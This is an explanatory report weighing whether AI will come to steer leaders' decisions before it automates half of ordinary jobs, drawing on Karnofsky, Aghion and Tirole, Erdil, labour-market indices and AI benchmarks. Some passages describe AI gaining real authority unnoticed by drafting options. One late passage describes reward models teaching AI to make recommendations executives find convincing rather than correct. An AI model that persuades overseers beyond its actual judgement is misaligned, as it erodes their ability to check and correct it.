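# Will AI Reach Top Decision Roles Before It Automates Most Ordinary Jobs?

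## The question and its two milestones

Automation is the transfer of work from people to machines. Electricity ended the jobs of lamplighter and elevator operator, and computers largely ended those of switchboard operator and file clerk, as Angelo (2026) recounts in *Fortune*. Artificial intelligence (AI) extends automation to reading, writing, calculating and weighing options. Office jobs consist largely of these tasks, as do the jobs of chief executives and heads of government. Two changes are therefore possible, and nobody knows which will happen first. Machines may take over most ordinary jobs, and AI may come to make or steer the decisions of the people who run companies and countries.

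People usually expect automation to replace simple, repetitive jobs first, skilled jobs later, and the people in charge last, if at all. Much of the current worry about AI fits this expectation. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, predicted in 2025 that AI could wipe out half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. Transformer's *Why no one can agree on what AI will do to jobs* contrasts his prediction with the view of people who study labour markets, who do not expect losses on that scale.

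The picture assumes that the harder a job is for people, the later machines will learn it. That may well be wrong. Software could prove theorems decades before any robot could reliably clear a dinner table, a pattern roboticists call Moravec's paradox. If the assumption fails, AI could become good at much of a chief executive's work while still bad at a cleaner's.

### Karnofsky's argument

The best-known case against the bottom-up picture is *“Technological unemployment” AI vs. “most important century” AI*, a short essay that Holden Karnofsky posted on his blog, Cold Takes, on October 7, 2021, more than a year before the release of ChatGPT. Karnofsky co-founded and ran the charity evaluator GiveWell and the grant-maker Open Philanthropy.

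If AI made truck drivers unnecessary, more than 3 million Americans would lose their jobs. Karnofsky expects they would find others, because after centuries of automation the unemployment rate when he wrote was about 5–6%, close to its level fifty years earlier. (He sets aside temporary unemployment between jobs, which he considers normal.) The drivers would stay out of work permanently only if AI outperformed them at essentially every task that anyone will pay for.

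That is a very demanding condition, and Karnofsky lists some of the work that might remain. People may want a human being to care for them. Robots can't do some physical jobs that suit human hands, and he thinks robot hardware improves more slowly than AI software. AI developers may pay people to produce training data in areas where their systems struggle, or to interview neighbours and collect information that is hard to get any other way. Richer consumers may want food from small, picturesque farms. Such jobs could even pay well, since automation elsewhere would make the economy richer and leave more money to spend on the people who do them.

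AI and robots would have to be extremely capable to leave low-skilled workers unable to find any work. Karnofsky's benchmark for this is machines that can do everything that, say, 10% of humans can do, which could require human-level language, logic, fine motor control and social interaction. He then considers how much further AI would have to go to do everything that successful scientists and engineers do. He calls such AI PASTA, for systems that automate scientific and technological advancement, and sees "a solid chance" that it comes before AI that makes low-skilled workers unemployable. PASTA might not need a human's motor control or social skills, and it could cause an explosion in productivity while every person still had some skill worth paying for.

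He is not certain about this, and grants that AI might outcompete low-skilled people within a few decades and high-skilled people only decades after that. This just seems odd to him, and he suspects that people who expect it are picturing AI as a kind of person. Three weeks later, in *Weak point in “most important century”*, he wrote that the weakest point in his wider case was the possibility that AI automates only 99% of what scientific progress needs. The same worry applies to leadership, where a person's approval could easily be part of the last 1%.

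Karnofsky's essay is about scientific work and does not discuss chief executives, ministers or presidents. A laboratory can use an AI scientist without anyone giving up a position of authority. Whether an AI that can do the best scientists' work would also steer the government depends on trust, law and the willingness of powerful people to take its advice.

His comparison also has a gap at the other end, because his late event is low-skilled people being unable to find any work at all. That is much harder to reach than the automation of the jobs they hold today. His truck drivers, for example, have lost their old jobs but are all employed. Machines could take over more than half of today's jobs in this way, one occupation after another, with AI still far short of his yardstick. His argument is therefore strong against the idea that mass unemployability must come early, but much weaker as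 a reason to think that AI will reach the top before it has automated most existing jobs.

The writer Calum Chace, in *Forbes* (2025), shares Karnofsky's premise but draws a starker conclusion. He argues that as long as people can do some paid work that machines cannot, nearly everyone will have a job, though they will have to change jobs faster and faster. When machines master the last of that work, he expects an "avalanche" in which society may pass from full employment to full unemployment much faster than people imagine. He rejects the idea that jobs will vanish one profession at a time while unemployment slowly grows. He thinks 2040 is a reasonable possibility for the avalanche. He says no one knows whether it will come before or after superintelligence, but he expects a few years between the two. If Chace is right, unemployment figures will give little warning of the change and will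 be a poor guide to how much of today's work machines have already taken over.

### Human-level and superhuman AI

A top decision role is a post whose holder sets the direction of a government or a large company, such as minister, head of government, chief executive or board member. Ordinary jobs are mid- and low-level jobs, such as middle manager, office clerk, driver and cleaner.

Human-level AI does the full range of cognitive work about as well as a competent professional. Superhuman AI clearly outperforms the best people across cognitive work, including strategy and judgement. Both definitions leave out physical work, so a system could meet either one and still be unable to do manual jobs such as cleaning hotel rooms.

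Which milestone comes first depends largely on two quantities, the capability gap and the adoption lag. The capability gap is the number of years between human-level and superhuman AI. The adoption lag is the time between AI becoming able to do a kind of work and being widely used for it. If the capability gap is short and the adoption lag in ordinary jobs is long, leaders will have a superhuman adviser while most clerks and drivers are still working. If the gap is long, employers will have years to automate with AI that can do a clerk's job but that no president would obey.

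### Formal and real authority

It is harder to tell whether AI has reached a top decision role than whether a machine has replaced a switchboard operator, because the person with the title may not be the one who decides. *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) gave economists the standard terms for this distinction. Formal authority is the legal right to decide, and real authority is effective control over decisions. In the paper's examples from the top of organisations, shareholders have limited control over the board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp what the divisions propose. Aghion and Tirole also write that a country's president controls only a small number of the executive branch's decisions.

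Their model has a superior with formal authority and a subordinate who looks into possible projects. The superior learns enough to judge the projects with probability E, and the subordinate does so with probability e. There are three outcomes:

- The superior knows the projects (probability E). She picks the one she likes best, which earns her a profit B.
- She does not know them but the subordinate does (probability (1 − E) × e). He proposes his own favourite and she accepts it, because choosing blindly could land her with something much worse. On average his favourite earns her αB, where α is a number between 0 and 1 that stands for how closely their interests agree.
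- Neither of them knows (probability (1 − E) × (1 − e)), and nothing happens.

If g(E) is what it costs her to inform herself, her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E).

The middle term is the subordinate's real authority. As an illustration, if a head of government has time to master one issue in ten (E = 0.1) and her adviser has a well-grounded answer nine times in ten (e = 0.9), she decides 10% of issues herself, the adviser's proposal goes through on 81%, and nothing happens on the other 9%. Her legal powers are unchanged, and she could overrule the adviser at any time.

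In Aghion and Tirole's model, a superior who knows little is right to rubber-stamp a subordinate's proposals. They list the conditions that shift real authority to subordinates, including overload, urgency and the splitting of control among several superiors. Heads of government and of large companies face overload and urgency most of the time.

The subordinate in the model is a person with interests of his own, but his real authority comes from knowing more, and software could gain authority in the same way. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in management decisions, argues that a system that proposes the options and frames the trade-offs between them can acquire real authority even though managers still sign off. The paper also observes that in classical theories of delegation, the organisation can always redraw the limits of what it delegates through incentives, monitoring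 and internal controls. It can therefore take back this kind of authority, at least as long as someone is able to notice that the delegation has gone wrong.

*Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026) offers a practical test of whether human approval is substantive. The person who gives it must be able to inspect the relevant evidence and objections, ask for further checks, and genuinely override the recommendation. The paper is about research teams, but the test applies just as well to a cabinet. A minister with ten minutes to read a forty-page briefing has the formal power to override its recommendation but can hardly inspect the evidence and objections or ask for further checks.

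### Five degrees of involvement at the top

AI can take part in a leader's decisions to very different degrees.

1. **Consulted.** The leader, or the leader's staff, asks AI for facts, summaries or opinions, along with other sources.
2. **Drafts the options.** AI writes the list of choices from which the leader picks, with the case for and against each.
3. **Recommendation normally followed.** AI proposes a decision, and the leader adopts it in most cases without substantial change.
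4. **Decides subject to a human veto.** AI's decision takes effect unless a person steps in to stop it.
5. **Holds the office.** AI has the legal right to decide.

Formal authority stays entirely with people through the first three degrees. Real authority starts to shift much sooner, when AI drafts the options, because whoever writes the list also chooses what to leave off it. This can happen without the leader noticing. A minister who has never used a chatbot may be choosing among options written by a civil servant's AI tool.

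An AI system's advice can be "normally followed" without the system having any real authority, because it may only be telling a chief executive what she already thinks. The AI is steering decisions if the leader usually adopts its position after the two initially disagree. Outsiders can rarely observe these disagreements or how they are resolved, and a leader who relies heavily on AI has reasons to keep quiet about it.

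### Four measures for ordinary jobs

Claims about ordinary jobs are just as slippery, because commentators use "automation" for at least four things.

**Tasks AI could do.** Exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work AI could do or help with. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories*, released on August 27, 2026, sort 831 occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. Three of the five data sets behind the categories are theoretical, and two of those three are based on whether a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, could cut the time for a task by at least half. The Bureau states that its categories do not estimate worker replacement or separate work that AI takes over from work that it helps a person do. The categories also rank occupations only against one another, so they cannot show whether AI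 could do half of all work. The theoretical data sets assume AI no better than that of mid-2023, which is now far out of date.

**Tasks AI does.** The Bureau's other two data sets are based on records of actual use of Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (2026) calls its version "observed exposure". This measure identifies which of the tasks that language models could in theory speed up already show automated use in professional settings. According to Angelo, the main result is that actual adoption is a fraction of what the tools could do.

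**Employment lost** is the number of jobs for which employers no longer need a person because machines do the work. *The Capability Ladder* (2026), a paper on workforce training, distinguishes automation, in which AI substitutes for people in specific tasks, from displacement, the net fall in demand for labour after the effects of higher productivity. The two can move in opposite directions. If AI halves the cost of a service and customers buy three times as much of it, the firms that provide it may hire more people.

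**Occupations gone.** This measure counts occupations that have disappeared, such as lamplighting. It is the strictest of the four, since an occupation can shrink almost to nothing and still exist. Chace's example of lasting technological unemployment is the horse. By his figures, 22 million horses worked in the United States in 1915 and about two million live there today, a fall of about 90%, but horses have still not disappeared from the economy.

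### How the answer changes with the pair

Pairing the five degrees with the four measures gives twenty possible comparisons, even before anyone decides how many leaders or jobs must be involved. Some of these comparisons have easy answers.

| At the top | In ordinary jobs | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|
| Some leaders consult AI | Half of employment lost | The top; some leaders already do |
| AI drafts the options in most top decision roles | AI does half of the tasks | Unclear; much the same software would do both |
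| AI holds most top offices | AI could do half of the tasks | Ordinary jobs, almost certainly |
| AI holds most top offices | Most occupations gone | Unclear; neither may ever happen |
| Leaders in most top decision roles normally follow AI's recommendations | Half of ordinary jobs automated | Open |

People can agree on every fact and still disagree about which milestone comes first, because they define the milestones differently. One person may think AI has reached a top decision role when a prime minister uses a chatbot, while another may require an AI to hold the office itself. Similarly, one may treat scores for jobs' exposure to AI as job losses, while another may count an occupation as automated only when no one works in it.

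The rest of this report uses the comparison in the bottom row. The leadership milestone is reached when leaders in most top decision roles normally follow AI's recommendations. The jobs milestone is reached when half of the ordinary jobs that exist today are automated. A job is automated when machines do its work, so that an employer no longer needs a person for it. A truck driver's job still counts as automated if the driver has since found work as a carer.

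The two milestones compare influence over leaders with the replacement of workers, which favours AI reaching the top first because influence is easier to achieve. If the first milestone required AI to hold the offices itself, ordinary jobs would very probably come first for as long as law and custom reserve those offices for people. The uneven comparison is accepted here because different things matter in each case. A country's direction depends more on who in effect decides than on who formally holds office. What matters to a clerk is whether the employer still needs one, since a high exposure score does not by itself mean lost wages.

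### How few posts are at the top

The two milestones involve very different numbers of jobs. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Top Executives* puts the number of chief executive jobs in the United States at about 291,600 in 2025, which is about 0.17% of the 170.3 million total jobs reported in the Bureau's *Employment Projections* (2026). The Bureau's survey of employers, which leaves out the self-employed, gives a smaller share. Its *Occupational Employment and Wages* (2026) counts 204,350 chief executives among 155.5 million jobs in May 2025, or 0.13%.

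Even these figures are too high for the present purpose. The Bureau's description of chief executives takes in mayors, school superintendents and college presidents. Of the 291,600, 27% are self-employed, and some top executives run businesses in which they are the only worker. Board members and ministers would add some posts, but heads of large companies and of governments are plainly a small part of the total. (The 3.6 million general and operations managers, whom the Bureau also files under top executives, mostly direct daily operations and belong with ordinary jobs.)

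Even using the generous figure, the leadership milestone would require about 146,000 Americans to change how they make decisions. The jobs milestone would require machines to take over roughly 85 million jobs, nearly 600 times as many. A small number of posts can change quickly, and a single AI product could serve nearly all of them. But they won't necessarily change first, because the people who hold them have unusual power to refuse.

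The two events will also look very different in official statistics. A chief executive who follows AI's advice on everything still counts as one employed chief executive. The Bureau projects that the number of chief executives will grow by 3% between 2025 and 2035, which is compatible with any amount of AI influence on their decisions. It projects that total employment will grow by 3.5% over the same period, which suggests that its forecasters expect nothing like the jobs milestone in that decade, although they say they adjust for new technology conservatively.

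### Why the order matters

If machines take over most ordinary jobs, governments and large companies will have to decide how fast employers may lay people off, what to tax, and who receives an income without a wage. If the jobs milestone comes first, people will make those decisions, with AI as one adviser among several. If the leadership milestone comes first, AI will draft most of the response, and the officials who sign it may lack the time or knowledge to check it.

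That could turn out well or badly. An adviser that understands the economy better than any finance ministry might design a better settlement than tired politicians would. The outcome then depends on how well what the AI in fact promotes matches the leader's interests (α in Aghion and Tirole's terms), and on whether the leader's interests match those of the people losing their jobs. Chace notes that governments reacted quickly to Covid, but pandemics were not new and a rough blueprint existed. No such blueprint exists for a world without jobs, and he warns that a sudden onset without one could bring panic and mass starvation. If leaders are still making their own decisions when the job losses begin, they can still draw up a plan themselves, even if it comes late.

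The two events can also influence each other. Chief executives choose how quickly their firms automate, so an AI system whose recommendations they normally follow would greatly affect how soon the jobs milestone is reached.

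## Which kinds of work AI learns first

AI can steer a chief executive or replace a clerk only if it can do much of the work. Two theories predict which work it will learn first, and their predictions for executives differ. Moravec's paradox suggests that AI will learn much of senior management early, because people are so uneven at it. The theory of reinforcement learning, the training method behind much of AI's recent progress, suggests that it will learn this work late, because nobody can quickly check whether a strategic decision was right. Neither theory predicts that software alone will take over physical work.

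### Erdil's version of Moravec's paradox

Computers could multiply ten-digit numbers in the 1950s, but they didn't match people at outlining each cat in a photograph until the 2010s. In his 1988 book *Mind Children*, the roboticist Hans Moravec used evolution to explain why some tasks that are hard for people are easy for computers, and vice versa. Seeing and moving draw on a billion years of animal experience, while abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. In *Moravec's paradox and its implications* (2024), Ege Erdil, then a researcher at Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI, used this explanation to forecast which jobs AI will affect first.

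Erdil compares how much information the brain and the genome hold. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, and recording the strength of each would take about 100 terabytes. He estimates that the genome holds only about 400 megabytes, so genes can set only how the brain is built and how it learns. Each person has to learn the rest in one lifetime. Today's AI systems use at least as much computing power as a brain and learn from far more data than a person does, so they would already be superhuman if their learning methods were as good as the brain's. Erdil concludes that evolution must have given people better methods for the tasks they still do better.

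Evolution could do this only for skills that are old and matter a great deal for survival and reproduction. Perception and movement meet both conditions. Basic communication is old too, but being good at it helps an animal little when the others around it are bad at it. The reasoning that sets people apart from chimpanzees is too new.

Nobody can measure how strongly evolution optimized a skill, so Erdil proposes using how much people differ at it after the same amount of training as a proxy. Mathematicians could easily differ tenfold in productivity, but people's metabolisms don't differ that much in efficiency. He expects AI to automate a task earlier when the gap between the typical person and the best is wider. He treats this as one signal among many and expects the supply of training data to matter too.

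Under this rule, AI should learn four kinds of work early: the abstract parts of mathematics and science, software engineering, art that needs no physical skill, and "substantial parts of high-level management roles". Erdil thinks that running large organisations is a very new skill, that people are particularly bad at it, and that senior managers differ massively in how well they do it. AI should take longer to learn the work of car mechanics, plumbers and surgeons.

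He expects AI to make managers much more productive but not to replace them. He sees compelling social and legal reasons for people to keep these jobs, and he expects the shortage of data to be particularly severe in management. Higher productivity is compatible with the leadership milestone but doesn't imply it, because a chief executive could do twice as much work with AI and still make her own decisions.

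Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story* that AI will reach human level first where it has the biggest advantage over people in data and the smallest disadvantage in learning methods. He defends this way of forecasting against the more common one of extrapolating from current systems. For example, a table of AI's important abilities that the *Harvard Business Review* printed in 2016 did not mention programming, mathematics or answering questions. Executive work looks promising on learning methods but poor on data, so its place in the order is uncertain even if Erdil's theory is right.

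### Schaal's index

Jacob Schaal of the London School of Economics turned Erdil's theory into a ranking of American occupations. Schaal (2025), in *A theory-based AI automation exposure index*, had three AI models score about 19,000 tasks from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of what people in each occupation do. A task gets 0, 1 or 2 points on each of four factors, and 2 always means easiest to automate:

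- **Performance variance (PV).** Trained professionals differ widely at the task (2) or hardly at all (0).
- **Data abundance (DA).** Many digital examples of the task exist (2) or almost none (0).
- **Tacit knowledge (TK).** A beginner can follow clear procedures (2), or the task takes years of experience that people struggle to put into words (0).
- **Algorithmic gap (AG).** The human brain has little natural advantage at the task (2) or a large one (0), for example because the task needs touch or social understanding.

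The task's exposure is the plain average,

E = (PV + DA + TK + AG) / 4,

and an occupation's exposure is the average over its tasks, with core tasks counting double.

Schaal sorted the occupations into ten groups. Management, the sciences and STEM were the most exposed, and construction, agriculture and maintenance were the least. Exposure also tends to rise with pay.

This result is weaker evidence than it seems that AI will reach the top early. Chief executives are only one of dozens of occupations in management, and most of the others are ordinary jobs by the definition used here. The index also can't confirm Erdil's forecast, because Schaal built the index from Erdil's theory. Its close match with the forecast shows that the AI raters applied the theory faithfully, but not whether AI will in fact learn management early.

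### Training by reward

Erdil points out that language models do many things nobody knows how to program, contrary to economists' earlier view that computers could only take over tasks whose steps a programmer could write down. AI still learns tasks more easily when they have a clear measure of success, because developers can train it on them by reinforcement learning. The AI attempts a task many times, a person or program scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. This works best when attempts take few resources and scoring is quick and accurate.

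Tomei and Klein Teeselink (2026), in *What Jobs Can AI Learn?*, estimate how feasible such training is for 17,951 O*NET tasks in 894 occupations. An AI model does the scoring here too. It first applies a gate, in which any task that needs a human body, such as laying a floor, gets zero. In the current version of the paper 43.9% of the scored tasks fail at this point. The model then gives every remaining task a score from 1 to 10 on eight dimensions, which range from how objectively someone can verify the result to how soon feedback arrives. If S is the average of the eight scores, the task's index is

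RL = (S − 1) / 9 × 100.

A task's score ranges from 0, if all eight of its ratings are 1, to 100, if all eight are 10. An occupation's index is the average of its tasks' scores, weighted by each task's importance to the job.

The index averages 37.0 for entry-level positions, 42.9 for mid-level positions and 34.2 for executives. Entry-level and executive positions score lower than mid-level ones for quite different reasons.

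Physical work lowers the entry-level average. In a stockroom job, for example, half of the tasks might be physical work that software can't do, which scores 0, and the other half might be tasks such as updating stock records, which score 70. The job's index would be 35, about the same as the executive average, even though AI could learn half of the job very well.

Executives do few physical tasks, and their low learnability scores come from the thinking their work requires. Tomei and Klein Teeselink say that AI can help chief executives, musicians and microbiologists with reading and writing, but is hard to train to make the decisions underlying their work. That work has no objective measure of success, nobody can simulate the setting, and feedback is subjective or comes very late. The paper ranks 48 occupations in the upper half for exposure to language models but in the lower half for learnability.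 Managers and executives hold 44% of the positions in these occupations, compared with 18% across all occupations.

The index scores occupations, and people of executive rank work in many of them, so the figure of 34.2 is not specific to chief executives. In some of these occupations, such as accounting, most tasks are far easier to check than a chief executive's.

AI also has to learn a much smaller share of the job to reach the leadership milestone than to automate most ordinary occupations. Most occupations mix digital and physical tasks, so an employer may still need a stockroom worker long after AI has learned to keep the records. But a chief executive can follow AI's advice on every large decision and still handle the meetings, speeches and negotiations herself.

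### The data and feedback problem

An employee who is paid the wrong amount will usually complain within a month. A company that buys a rival may need five years to find out whether the purchase paid off, and by then the economy has changed and the people who made the decision may have left. The company never finds out what would have happened without the purchase.

Luck makes the lesson harder still to read. Suppose that half of a company's acquisitions succeed, and that a better way of choosing them would raise the share to 60%. At the usual statistical standards (5% significance and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of acquisitions needed under each method is about

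(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / 0.1² ≈ 384.

Very few companies ever make that many acquisitions. Heads of government make comparable decisions even less often, since a country may join a war or change its currency once in a generation.

Boards and cabinets also leave poor records of their decisions, because they talk in private and their minutes seldom give the real reasons. AI can read many press releases announcing acquisitions, but very few honest accounts of why the boards agreed to them. Developers could let AI practise on simulated companies, and researchers already run trials in which AI manages small businesses, but simulated practice is useful only to the extent that the simulated customers and rivals behave like real ones.

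Human leaders face the same problem. No chief executive gets to learn from 384 acquisitions either, which may be one reason Erdil finds people so bad at the job. AI could give better advice than a leader's present advisers while still being far from good at strategy. A company that sold AI advice to thousands of firms could also learn from more acquisitions in a year than any executive sees in a career, if its customers agreed to share the results. But it could only get that data once many firms were already using AI for such decisions.

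### One acquisition and one payroll

Two examples show how the methods differ. A chief executive decides whether to buy a competitor, and a payroll clerk checks time sheets and calculates what each employee is owed. The illustrative scores below follow the two papers' published scoring instructions but do not come from their data.

On Schaal's four factors the tasks come out close together:

| Factor (0 to 2) | Acquisition | Payroll |
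|---|---|---|
| Performance variance | 2 | 0 |
| Data abundance | 1 | 1 |
| Tacit knowledge | 0 | 2 |
| Algorithmic gap | 1 | 2 |
| **Exposure (average)** | **1.00** | **1.25** |

Erdil's rule uses only the first row, where the acquisition leads by the largest possible margin. Tacit knowledge cancels that lead, because the skill in which people differ most is also the one they find hardest to explain. The payroll task ends up slightly ahead overall, even though management is among the most exposed groups in Schaal's index. One more point for the acquisition on the last factor would make it a tie.

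The reinforcement-learning index separates them much more clearly:

| Dimension (1 to 10, where 10 is easiest to train) | Acquisition | Payroll |
|---|---|---|
| Someone can verify the result objectively | 2 | 9 |
| A computer can simulate the setting cheaply | 2 | 9 |
| The relevant information exists in digital form | 3 | 8 |
| One case is much like the next | 2 | 7 |
| Few decisions depend on earlier ones | 2 | 7 |
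| Feedback is quick and detailed | 1 | 9 |
| Software can operate the tools | 6 | 7 |
| The task leaves a product that others can grade | 5 | 9 |
| **Average** | **2.875** | **8.125** |
| **Index (0 to 100)** | **20.8** | **79.2** |

For comparison, tasks that pass the gate average 52.0. A one-point change on one dimension moves the index by only 1.4, so reasonable disagreements over individual scores would not reverse this order.

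The paper calls a simulable setting a prerequisite, because training by reward is impractical without one, but the index's formula only averages simulability with the other seven dimensions. A task that scored ten on those seven and one on simulability would get 87.5. The index may therefore overrate some tasks that developers would find very hard to train AI on.

An acquisition also involves smaller tasks, such as valuing the target from its accounts, reading its contracts, checking whether competition law allows the deal and drafting the offer. These tasks would all score well above 20.8, since an expert can check most of them within days. AI could become excellent at this preparatory work while remaining a mediocre judge of whether to buy. The board would then choose among options that AI had drafted.

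### Doubts about the paradox

In *Fact checking Moravec's paradox* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan argues that nobody has ever tested the paradox. A proper test would take a sample of all tasks, rate how hard each is for people and for AI, and check whether the tasks that are harder for people tend to be easier for AI. Narayanan thinks AI researchers see this pattern because they pay attention only to tasks that fit it. He says they ignore tasks that are easy for both people and machines, such as tic-tac-toe, and tasks that are hard for both, such as predicting share prices or hit songs, because they don't find them interesting.

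An earlier essay, *Moravec's Paradox Comes From The Availability Heuristic*, reaches a milder conclusion. It accepts that some tasks that are easy for people are hard for computers, but argues that the difficulty of a task for people is unrelated to its difficulty for computers, rather than opposite to it. If so, we can infer almost nothing about how well AI will run a large company from how hard people find it.

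These objections weaken the popular slogan more than Erdil's claim, which is only that difficulty for people and difficulty for AI are weakly related. He calls his own picture speculative, and he doesn't test his rule about variation. One reader of his essay on the Effective Altruism Forum objected that physical skill varies enormously too, since hardly anyone could become an Olympic gymnast however much they trained. Another replied that everyday movement varies far less. An ordinary 30-year-old could walk a marathon in about nine hours, roughly 4.5 times as long as the fastest runners take, but would lose to the best chess players even if given 4.5 times as long to think.

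Executive work is a harder case for the rule because companies' results depend heavily on luck. Judging chief executives by those results overstates how much they differ in skill, so the rule will put their work too early in the order. Finance shows how this can happen. Schaal's scoring instructions use designing trading strategies as the model case of a high-variance task, which counts in favour of automation, but Narayanan lists predicting share prices among the problems on which there is essentially no progress.

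He also rejects the evolutionary explanation. Reasoning may have evolved recently, but it may depend on abilities animals developed over hundreds of millions of years, and there may be no separate skill of abstract reasoning that a machine could learn in isolation. Early reasoning programs did well in closed worlds with fixed rules, such as chess, but failed on real problems that required common sense. Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, a podcast with Erdil, itself lists common sense and agency (the ability to pursue a goal through many steps) among the skills that are still hard for AI despite its gains in reasoning.

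Narayanan is sceptical of claims that AI will soon be superhuman at running a company or a government. One limit he proposes is the lack of verifiers, since nobody can give an AI immediate, accurate feedback on millions of legal arguments, as a chess program gets on millions of games. Much the same obstacle lowers chief executives' scores in the reinforcement-learning index, so his argument against the first theory lends some support to the second.

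Researchers used to cite computer vision as a standard example of the paradox, until AI became much better at recognising objects around 2012 and 2013. Narayanan thinks a similar breakthrough could happen in robotics, and he warns against counting on robotics to stay difficult. Such a breakthrough would bring the jobs milestone closer but barely affect the leadership milestone.

### AI models as raters

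Both indices rely on AI models' ratings of what AI can learn. Tomei and Klein Teeselink gave three models from different developers the same instructions, and the models' scores for occupations correlated at 0.965 to 0.971, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But models trained on much the same text may make the same mistakes.

A comparison with human judgement is less reassuring. Tyna Eloundou and colleagues (2024) had both people and GPT-4 label tasks by whether a language model could halve the time they take. Across all occupations, the reinforcement-learning index correlates strongly with both sets of labels, at 0.854 for the human labels and 0.912 for GPT-4's. Much of this comes from the easy distinction between physical and office work. Without the tasks that fail the gate, the correlation falls to 0.379 for GPT-4's labels and −0.102 for the human labels. The index is meant to measure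 something different from Eloundou's labels, so a low correlation isn't a failure in itself. But it is odd that the index correlates better with GPT-4's labels than with the human ones. Only ratings by human experts on the same eight dimensions could show whether the AI raters are biased.

The choice of rater also affects how executives compare with other workers. In an earlier version of the paper, which used an older model, the average was 33.6 for entry-level positions, 36.7 for mid-level positions and 26.8 for executives. Executives trailed entry-level workers by 6.8 points in that version and trail them by 2.8 in the current one. Their gap with mid-level workers changed less, from 9.9 points to 8.7. It is therefore fairly safe to say that executive work is harder to train AI for than mid-level work, but the order of executives and entry-level workers could easily change with the next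 model.

Job titles may also sway the scores. One of Schaal's three raters gave suspiciously high scores to almost every job with "technician" in the title, including those in pharmacy and forestry. Tomei and Klein Teeselink deliberately tell their rater to consider the occupation, so drafting a letter scores lower for a chief executive than for a legal secretary. That is reasonable where the chief executive's letter is harder to write. But the instructions also mention the stakes. High stakes affect adoption, because they make people more reluctant to hand a task over, but they don't make the task harder to learn.

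Hiring data offer a check that doesn't rely on model ratings, though the evidence so far is weak. The earlier version of the paper found that job openings fell by 2.9% after the release of ChatGPT for each standard deviation of the index, but this result misses the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.085).

### From checkable tasks to strategy

If skill carried over fully from one kind of task to another, the feedback problem would hardly matter. Developers could train AI on mathematics and programming, where answers are easy to check, and it would also become good at strategy.

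Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Where and What to Reward?*, tested how far gains carry over between checkable and open-ended tasks. They trained copies of a small language model, with four billion parameters, on 5,000 prompts each, using the same method but different kinds of reward. They trained one copy on competition mathematics and rewarded each correct final answer. They trained another on open-ended conversation, where no correct answer exists, using rewards from a reward model, a separate AI system trained on human preferences to score whole responses.

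| Training | Mathematics (MATH500, % correct) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2, % of comparisons won) |
|---|---|---|
| None of this training | 71.6 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, reward for correct answers | 79.8 | 29.9 |
| Conversation, reward model | 79.2 | 61.2 |

Training on mathematics improved conversation a great deal, but only 45% as much as training on conversation directly (71% on a second conversation test, Arena-Hard). Training on more checkable questions didn't help. A model of the same size that other researchers had trained on 46 times as many won 30.3% of its comparisons. Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics directly, giving 93% of the gain.

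The experiment weakens both simple predictions about executive work. Training on tasks with checkable answers also improves performance on open-ended ones, so AI's judgement in open-ended matters should improve even if nobody can verify strategic decisions. But only part of the gain carries over, so a system that excels at mathematics may not excel at strategy. Yin and colleagues found the same asymmetry in the other models they tried, but the largest had eight billion parameters, and replying well to a chat message is very different from making a good decision about a merger. The gap could be much larger or smaller in the most capable systems.

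The result does suggest a way around the feedback problem. Developers could ask experienced executives to compare strategy papers, train a reward model on their preferences and use it to score millions of recommendations. Approval is a large part of the aim in conversation, but in strategy it is only a proxy for how the decision turns out, and experts can agree on a plan that fails. An AI trained this way would learn to make recommendations that executives find convincing, and they might come to follow it routinely well before its judgement was better than their own.

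## How far ordinary jobs have been automated

By late 2026 AI had replaced very few people in ordinary jobs. The US unemployment rate was 4.0% in November, according to Newsroom America's *US Payrolls Essentially Unchanged in November, Jobless Rate Holds at 4.0%* (2026), and payroll records show no broad loss of jobs to AI. Yet in one large test of office tasks, experts judged the best AI's work to be at least as good as a professional's about three times in four. These findings are compatible because a capable AI replaces a clerk only if her employer buys it, gives it her tasks and has no other work for her.

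### Paid freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index tests whether AI can complete whole projects of the kind that freelancers do from home. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built the test, and Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (2025). Epoch AI's guide to the test, also called *Remote Labor Index*, lists 240 projects in 23 fields, which represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. The projects are worth $144,000 in total, according to The Decoder, a news site about AI. An average project therefore takes a professional about 25 hours and costs about $600.

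An AI agent, a system that can carry out a long series of steps with ordinary software, receives the client's brief and files and produces the finished work. Human judges compare its work with a paid professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the judges find the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the test came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives the latest scores as 8.3% for Anthropic's Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for its Fable 5, or about 38 of 240 projects. With so few projects, chance could move the top score by about five points either way, which is too little to explain a sixfold rise. AI companies have released stronger models since, so the top score is probably higher now.

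Some of the rise comes from a better set-up. The Center gave the newer models up to 24 hours per project and access to more than 30 professional applications. It also added a second agent that criticises each draft as a demanding client would, until the agent accepts the draft or the budget runs out.

The money matters too. The Center capped spending at $150 per project for Fable 5. If a client paid that much for every attempt and could use only 15.8% of the results, each usable project would cost

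$150 / 0.158 ≈ $950,

which is more than the freelancer's $600, even before anyone checks the work. The cap is an upper limit and many attempts cost less, so this is the worst case. A client who knew in advance which projects AI could handle would pay far less. Still, a success rate of 16% does not let an employer dispense with 16% of its designers, because somebody has to find out which results are good.

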